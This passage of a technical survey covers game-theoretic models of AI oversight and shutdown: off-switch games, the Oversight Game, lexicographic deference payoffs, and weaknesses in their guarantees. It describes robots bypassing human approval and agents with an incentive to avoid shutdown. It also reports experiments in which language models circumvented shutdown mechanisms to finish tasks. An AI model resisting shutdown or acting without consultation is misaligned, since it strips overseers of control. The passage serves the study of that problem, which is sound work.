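If the robot always asks, even a perfectly rational operator learns nothing from a request, so she approves the hazardous grasps along with the safe ones. Removing the penalty for asking would raise the payoff in the second row only to 49. In several of the earlier examples, requiring the robot to ask every time lowered the payoff very little, but here it prevents the operator from treating a request as a warning.

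The failure depends on another feature of the model, however. The robot can only go ahead or ask, whereas the robot in a PO-OSG can also shut itself down. With that option, a robot that knew the grasp was hazardous could simply not make it. Shutting down would be worth 0, and going ahead is worth

0.5 × (−840) + 0.5 × f_0H

where f_0H is the value of a hazardous grasp to a tolerant operator. Tong requires only that f_0H isn't negative. Unless it is above 840, a robot facing a myopic operator would do better to shut down than to go ahead. It is also hard to picture an operator who doesn't mind a toppled stack. The result fits better where people really do disagree about whether a side effect is acceptable and the robot has no authority to drop a task by itself. Tong's second example, a coding agent that finds a hidden fault in a change it is about to make for a non-technical chief executive,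 may come closer to this.

The model is also narrower than the PO-OSG, which allows any relationship between what the two players see. The two thresholds rely on the assumption that the operator's type and the hazard are independent, so the formulas would not apply as they stand if careful operators tended to work in the warehouses with the worst shelving. The full model is broader in one way, because an overseer may be able to substitute a different action instead of only switching the robot off.

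### Learning from accidents

In the repeated game, even a myopic operator can learn from what the robot does. Her values and the quality of the robot's proposals stay the same from round to round, and switching the robot off stops only the current grasp. She updates q after each outcome she sees. Once q passes q*, she starts to intervene when asked, and the robot has a reason to ask.

Tong calculates how long this takes if the robot keeps making the same hazardous proposal. It is easiest to follow in terms of the logarithm of the odds of a hazard. Each outcome adds the logarithm of its probability if the grasp is hazardous divided by its probability if the grasp is safe. Let η be the average size of this step when the grasp really is hazardous, L the distance from her starting point to the threshold, and M the largest possible upward step. The expected number of grasps before she crosses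 the threshold is then between

L/η and (L + M)/η

The average distance covered is the average step times the average number of steps. She must cover at least L and can overshoot by no more than one step, which is at most M.

For example, suppose the operator sees only whether an alarm goes off, which happens in 40 per cent of hazardous grasps and 20 per cent of safe ones. If an alarm costs her 4,650 and a quiet grasp gains her 1,700, the average payoffs are still −840 for a hazardous grasp and +430 for a safe one. An alarm adds 0.69 to the log-odds and a quiet grasp subtracts 0.29, so η is about 0.105. If she starts with a prior of 0.10, L is about 1.53, and she needs an average of between 14.6 and 21.2 hazardous grasps, losing an average of 840 on each.

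The bounds require every outcome that is possible in one case to be possible in the other, so they don't cover the original warehouse, where a safe grasp never topples a stack. She learns much faster there. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves that the grasp was hazardous. The only other outcome of a hazardous grasp is a normal pick. A normal pick is twice as likely after a hazardous grasp as after a safe one, so it raises her probability that the grasp was hazardous from 0.30 to 0.46. Either way, a single hazardous grasp puts her past q*, though it will usually have ended in an accident.

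### Paying to be believed later

The robot can also try to change her mind by asking before she is ready to act on the request. Tong supposes that she ignores the first request when deciding what to do, but then works out that the robot asks only about hazards, and stops the grasp from the second round on. The first request therefore loses 100 and prevents nothing in that round.

Let γ be the discount factor, the weight that a payoff in the next round has relative to one now. Tong compares a robot that asks about a hazardous grasp in every round with one that never asks. The first pays c_ask in every round. From the second round on, if the operator is careful, it also saves −f_1H − c_ov in each. The difference between the two is

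[ bγ(−f_1H − c_ov) − c_ask ] / (1 − γ)

which is positive when b is above b*/γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold in the warehouse rises from 0.12 to 0.13, and the gain is (378 − 100)/0.1 = 2,780. With a discount factor of 0.5, the threshold is 0.24. It is always higher than in the one-round game, because the robot pays now for a benefit that starts in the next round.

Tong acknowledges that this policy is not the best available. If the operator turns out to be tolerant, the robot loses 100 a round by continuing to ask about grasps that she will always allow. It could stop asking after the second round, when she allows the grasp despite already knowing about the hazard. With a discount factor of 0.9, that change alone would raise the gain from 2,780 to 3,185.

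Tong leaves open whether a robot should signal in this way or wait to ask until the operator has learned enough from outcomes to cross q*. On the numbers above, the early request wastes 100 in the original warehouse, because under both plans the first grasp goes ahead and the operator is ready to intervene from the second round. With the ambiguous alarm, signalling stops the harm after one grasp instead of 15 or more. Early signals are therefore worth sending when the consequences of a bad action are hard to recognise.

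Nobody has yet found the best policy for the repeated game. That policy might combine the two methods, and Tong doesn't know whether it would still have a simple threshold. Only what the players have learned carries over between rounds, so a toppled stack doesn't block the aisle in the next round. Tong says the main open problem is the version in which such effects persist.

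## Guarantees when the robot's payoff is not the human's (2025 and 2026)

A robot that bypasses the human in an optimal policy pair serves her if the common payoff covers everything she wants. The common payoff may leave something out, so Garber and colleagues argue that deference can be worth some loss of payoff. In the File Deletion Game, requiring the assistant to always ask lowers the common payoff by 3/4 of a point.

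Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the assistant is to have a different goal from the human. Suppose it values everything the human values but also gets a bonus each time code runs. With a bonus below 5 points, it still runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. With a larger bonus, it also runs modern code without asking, since acting earns the whole bonus and asking earns only 2.5 points plus half the bonus. The next table gives the human's payoff, which excludes the bonus.

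| Rule for the assistant | It shares her payoff | It also gets a bonus above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| it may make any move | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| it may ask or shut down | 5/4 | 1 |
| it must always ask | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the assistant to act alone lowers the human's payoff by half a point if their payoffs match and raises it by half a point if they don't, so the rule is worth having if she thinks a large bonus is more likely than not. Requiring the assistant to ask every time helps her only if she puts that probability above 60 per cent, and even then, just forbidding it to act alone does at least as well. The stricter rule is better only if she also minds the assistant dropping tasks without telling her.

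This calculation assumes that someone can list the ways the assistant's payoff might differ from the human's. Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for guarantees that don't need such a list.

### When a robot that gains by acting can't harm the human

*The Oversight Game*, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati published in October 2025 and later revised, gives the robot and the human separate rewards. Tong's warehouse game borrowed its interface, in which the robot chooses *play* (go ahead) or *ask* and the human simultaneously chooses *trust* or *oversee*. She can intervene only if the robot asks and she oversees. She may then let the proposal through, substitute another action or shut the system down for good. The robot's proposals come from a fixed, already trained policy, and each player maximises a discounted sum of their own rewards over many steps.

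The main theorem applies to *Markov potential games*. In such a game, each player's expected total reward is the sum of two parts:

- a *potential*, which is the same for both players and depends on both policies;
- a private term, which depends only on the *other* player's policy.

When a player changes only their own policy, their own total therefore changes by exactly as much as the potential changes. The theorem also requires an *ask-burden* assumption, which is that the human's private term doesn't fall when the robot switches from asking to playing in some state. This means she gets no separate benefit from being asked.

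Under these two conditions, if switching from *ask* to *play* in one state doesn't lower the robot's payoff, it doesn't lower the human's either. The robot's private term depends only on the human's policy, which hasn't changed, so any change in the robot's payoff equals the change in the potential. The human's payoff changes by the same amount plus the change in her private term, and neither is negative. The result extends to a series of such switches, as long as none of them lowers the robot's payoff and the human's policy stays the same.

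The guarantee concerns how well she does, not how much control she keeps, since a robot that plays can't be stopped. It also allows much less disagreement than the separate rewards suggest. Take one round in which overseeing always means shutdown, which is worth 0 to both players. Let the action be worth r to the robot and h to the human, let q be the probability that she oversees, and let c be what being asked costs her. When the robot plays instead of asking, it gains q × r and she gains q × h + c. Her private term therefore changes by

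q(h − r) + c

But her private term can't depend on her own policy, so this expression can't depend on q. That is possible only if h = r, so in this setting the potential condition already requires the robot and the human to value the action equally. Overman and Bayati show that the ask-burden assumption holds here if the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the robot, but the potential condition allows only the case where the two values are equal. The same argument applies over many rounds to any state that can't recur.

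Suppose a garden robot earns 3 points for every tree it fells, but the owner loses 2 points if it fells a particular tree. The robot gains by felling that tree without asking. The theorem doesn't rule out this harm to the owner, because the game has no potential function.

Consultation may still reduce the two players' payoffs by different amounts. The ask-burden assumption holds if being asked lowers the human's payoff, but fails if asking lowers only the robot's. Suppose an action is worth −0.03 to both players, asking lowers the robot's payoff by 0.05, and the human would stop the action at no loss to herself. The robot then does better to act without asking and lose 0.03, so the human also loses 0.03 that she could have avoided.

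Two weaker results allow for more disagreement. If the two players' totals never differ by more than δ, a robot that gains more than 2δ by playing also makes the human better off. This is simple arithmetic and needs no potential. The other result supposes that each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ at every step. With a discount factor of γ, a switch to *play* that doesn't hurt the robot can then cost the human at most

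4κ / (1 − γ)

This limit can be too large to be useful. In one experiment in the revised version, the players share a penalty of 50 for entering lava, but only the robot is penalised for asking and only the human for overseeing, so κ is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the first version used for a similar task, the limit would allow the human to lose up to 200 points, equal to the penalty for four falls into the lava. The trained pair avoided the lava completely. The robot asked at about 40 per cent of steps and the human oversaw at about 32 per cent.

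### Training the two players to consult each other

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward. Overman and Bayati suggest a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing, which a person could specify without understanding the robot's original task. They prove that the best pair of policies for this reward is safe and has the lowest consultation penalties that safety allows. Whenever the pair is about to do something unsafe, it could instead ask and oversee at every remaining step. The total penalty for doing so is at most the sum of the two consultation penalties divided by 1 − γ, so unsafe actions are never optimal if their penalty is larger than this.

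In their first experiment, the deduction was 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing, and γ was 0.99. The limit is therefore 15, well below the penalty of 50. A robot first learned to cross a 15-by-15 grid. The researchers then declared a quarter of the open squares off limits and trained only the choice of when to consult. The simulated overseer didn't know the way and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Violations fell to zero and the robot still reached its goal, though by a less efficient route.

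The theory doesn't guarantee this outcome. When the players learn separately, the convergence theorem guarantees only a pair of strategies that neither player can improve alone. At a dangerous step, their shared reward is as follows.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Robot plays | −50 | −50.05 |
| Robot asks | −50.1 | −0.15 |

If the human trusts, asking adds only a penalty, and the same is true of overseeing if the robot plays. Always playing and trusting is therefore an equilibrium, even though it leads the pair into danger. As in the File Deletion Game, both players must change at once to escape this equilibrium. In the experiment, both players consulted often at first and became more selective later, which helped them avoid it.

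The revised version repeats the exercise with two copies of a language model, one playing the robot and the other the human. In one task, a user asks the assistant to unlock the front door for everyone invited to tonight's party, but doesn't say which email is the invitation or when access should end. Asking about those two steps alone earns about 11 points on average, always asking earns −18 and never asking earns −32. (The appendix gives about 21 for the first figure, but its own costs and rewards imply between 10.5 and 12.6.)

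After training on 114 such tasks, the assistant asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, averaged over ten runs. The simulated overseer stepped in at 99.8 per cent of risky steps and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. Both models' prompts already included instructions to be careful when a task was risky or ambiguous, and the models consulted at about 85 per cent of risky steps before any training, so they mostly learned when not to consult. They also had the same reward, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when interests diverge.

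Overman and Bayati recover the 2016 off-switch game by allowing only one decision, having the human always oversee, and limiting her to approving the action or shutting the robot down. *Play* then means bypassing the switch and *ask* means waiting. The robot loses its third move, shutting itself down, but it never needed that move with a rational human. More importantly, both players in Overman and Bayati's game see the state. The robot in the 2016 game waits because the human knows something it doesn't, whereas theirs asks because only the human can replace an action that its fixed policy would otherwise carry out.

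### Ranking deference above the task

A designer can also make the robot value deference for its own sake. Nayebi replaces the single payoff with five, in order of priority:

1. deference, worth +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or shutting down;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. the ordinary task payoff, which lies between −B and B.

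The robot maximises a weighted sum of the five. The weights are far enough apart that the robot always waits in a one-round PO-OSG, whatever the two players have observed and however often the human makes mistakes.

In the File Deletion Game, for example, B is 5, and weights of 40, 30, 22, 21 and 1 meet the theorem's conditions if every irreversible action scores −1/2 or worse on the fourth payoff. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 40 = 80 points. Lying and telling the truth differ by 44 points, the largest possible difference in reversibility is worth 21, and the largest possible difference in the task payoff is worth 10. These add up to only 75, so nothing the robot knows about the code can make it wait less, whereas in Garber and colleagues' examples the robot's information could.

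The second payoff is missing from this sum because it never changes under Nayebi's definition. The switch counts as working in a state if waiting there and receiving the answer OFF leads to a shutdown state. But the definition of a shutdown state includes every state that results from waiting and receiving OFF, so the switch always counts as working, even if OFF does nothing. Detecting a broken switch would require a separate test of whether the robot had stopped. With that test, the first weight would have to be larger, unless waiting could never weaken the switch.

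A robot with built-in deference does not have to lose the 3/4 of a point that always waiting loses in the File Deletion Game. It can also send messages, and its last-ranked payoff gives it a reason to send useful ones. If it reports the type of code each time it asks, the human and the robot earn the full 2 points, as before.

That depends on the last-ranked payoff being hers. Suppose that modern code loses only 2 points on version 1.0, as in the earlier variant, and that the robot's task payoff simply rewards running code. An empty message counts as truthful, so the robot can say nothing. The human then learns nothing from being asked, so she approves everything and earns 5/4 instead of 2. She gains nothing from her veto, even though the robot always waits for her decision and never lies.

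Nayebi proves that neither full deference nor benefit to the human implies the other. Guaranteeing that a fully deferential robot's expected task payoff is at least zero requires two more conditions. The human must choose OFF whenever her information makes inaction look better, and inaction must be worth at least zero on average. The first condition is strong. If the garden owner errs 70 per cent of the time, the robot still waits for her, and they lose a point on average. Even when the guarantee holds, it is weak, because a robot that did nothing would earn zero.

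### Errors, and more than one round

A real system would have to learn these payoffs from data and would plan imperfectly. For one round, Nayebi shows that the probability of a failure, meaning that the robot doesn't wait, lies or does something irreversible, is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With the weights above, C is about 2.3. To keep the probability of failure below 1 per cent, a perfect planner would need a model error of at most about 0.001, when the deference payoff alone varies by 80 points.

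The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error in any possible situation. A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong in the rare cases an off switch is meant for.

The theorem for many rounds has a more serious limitation. The robot adds up its payoffs over time, so points for deferring now compete with points for deferring later. Suppose the human is about to choose OFF, and a robot that has shut down earns nothing afterwards. With the weights above, waiting earns the robot 40 points for deference. If it acts instead and can then wait safely in every later round, it gives up those 40 points but, with a discount factor of 0.9, earns 40 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 360 later. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown so that it can keep earning points for deference.

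Nayebi's conditions exclude such cases by requiring each gap between the weights to exceed anything the robot could gain in later rounds:

gap > 2 × (largest payoff in one round) × γ / (1 − γ)

The smallest gap can't exceed the fourth weight, and the largest payoff in one round is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are larger. So γ / (1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which puts γ below 1/9. Meeting all three gap conditions lowers the limit to 1/11. The theorem therefore covers only robots that value a payoff in the next round at less than 1/11 of the same payoff now. It doesn't cover the earlier warehouse example, which used a discount factor of 0.9.

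Even for such short-sighted robots, the limit on the probability of failure soon becomes useless. A failure in a late round hardly affects the discounted total, so a nearly perfect planner could still fail then. With γ at 0.09, the limit after ten rounds is 2.8 billion times what the first round contributes to it.

Two other parts of the theorem also promise little:

- **Loss of control.** A meter runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). The limit on the probability that it passes a given level is never below 61 per cent, and over ten rounds it is at least 95 per cent.
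- **Net benefit.** The guarantee requires the worst expected task payoff in any safe situation to be at least B, the highest payoff possible. Even if it equals B, the formula allows no error at all. One reason is that it lets inaction be worth as much as the best action.

The one-round result is much stronger. In one round, a large enough reward for waiting makes the robot wait regardless of what it knows. The theorem for many rounds doesn't yet extend this to a robot that plans ahead.

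Nayebi also proves that no program can tell, for every robot and environment, whether the robot will ever break the rules, since such a program would solve the halting problem. Testing for a fixed number of steps is possible, and Nayebi claims that a fast randomised test can establish that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. But random trials can only show that violations are rare. For example, a robot that misbehaves only when it guesses the answer to a hard puzzle would pass almost every trial.

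### Orders that no task can outweigh

Nayebi's weights work because the task payoff has a limit. Without one, a valuable enough task would outweigh any finite reward for deference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, therefore make obedience to a shutdown order infinitely more important than the task.

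In their version of the assistance game, every option comes with an instruction to shut down or stay on. Suppose first that the human's preferences about shutdown don't depend on her preferences about the task, so the robot can add the two values. If it gives shutdown a fixed value, it will prefer to be off or on regardless of what she has said. The value must therefore depend on her instruction, so that shutting down is better when she says "shut down" and staying on is better when she doesn't.

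The reward for obeying can still be too small. If obeying is worth 100 points and finishing a task is worth 150, the robot should evade the order. Benavoli and colleagues remove this possibility with a *lexicographic* payoff, which ranks options by obedience first and uses the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of task points adds up to one point of obedience.

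Absolute priority also has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan does the job well but carries a one-in-a-billion chance that the robot will miss a shutdown order, while another carries no such risk but achieves nothing. A robot with strictly lexicographic preferences must choose the useless plan. With finite weights of the size used above, the same risk would lower the first plan's score by less than a millionth of a point.

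Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a language model could give its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, this kind of priority over users' requests. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models became *more* likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. Developers already intend the system prompt to take precedence, so specifying that an instruction has priority doesn't ensure that a trained model will follow it.

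The other change concerns people who can't rank their options. Suppose the garden owner can't say whether she prefers the tree's shade or a sunnier lawn. If the robot makes her choose, she may say ON one day and OFF the next. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will conclude that she often makes mistakes. At an apparent error rate of one half, waiting is worth 6 − 5 = 1 under the earlier formula and felling the tree without asking is worth 2, so the robot stops consulting her.

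She hasn't made a mistake, because neither answer was wrong. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must allow for *incomplete* preferences, in which she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Current methods for training language models on human preferences usually ask people to pick the better of two answers, so people can't report that their preferences are incomplete.

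### When an opponent can hear the advice

When players have a common payoff, better information never lowers the best payoff they can achieve, but this guarantee fails once somebody with opposing interests can use the information too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system whose goal is to help a defender without helping an attacker. The system can't tell which of them is asking, so both receive any advice it gives.

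In one game, a treasure is in one of two places with equal probability, and a defender and an attacker each choose a place to search. If only one of them finds the treasure, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, her expected payoff rises to 3/4, because the attacker looks in the wrong place half the time. If the AI tells both players, both find the treasure and each gets 1/2.

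Public advice doesn't help her in that game, and it harms her if the game is changed slightly so that the attacker is stronger and takes the whole treasure when both find it.

| Who hears the advice | Defender's payoff in the original game | Defender's payoff if the attacker is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| only the defender | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| both players | 1/2 | 0 |

In the changed game, the defender can do well only if the attacker looks in the wrong place, and public advice removes that possibility. Ignoring the advice doesn't restore her payoff, because the attacker will still use it.

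The AI can sometimes do better by revealing only part of what it knows. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game in which selective advice helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker, while revealing everything does not achieve this.

They also prove a version for players who lack computing power rather than information. In almost all two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's with a comparatively easy calculation. If the AI publishes enough for the defender to find her best strategy in every such game, an attacker with at least her computing power, and enough for that calculation, can find his too. The AI can give this much help to the defender alone only if it knows whom it is talking to.
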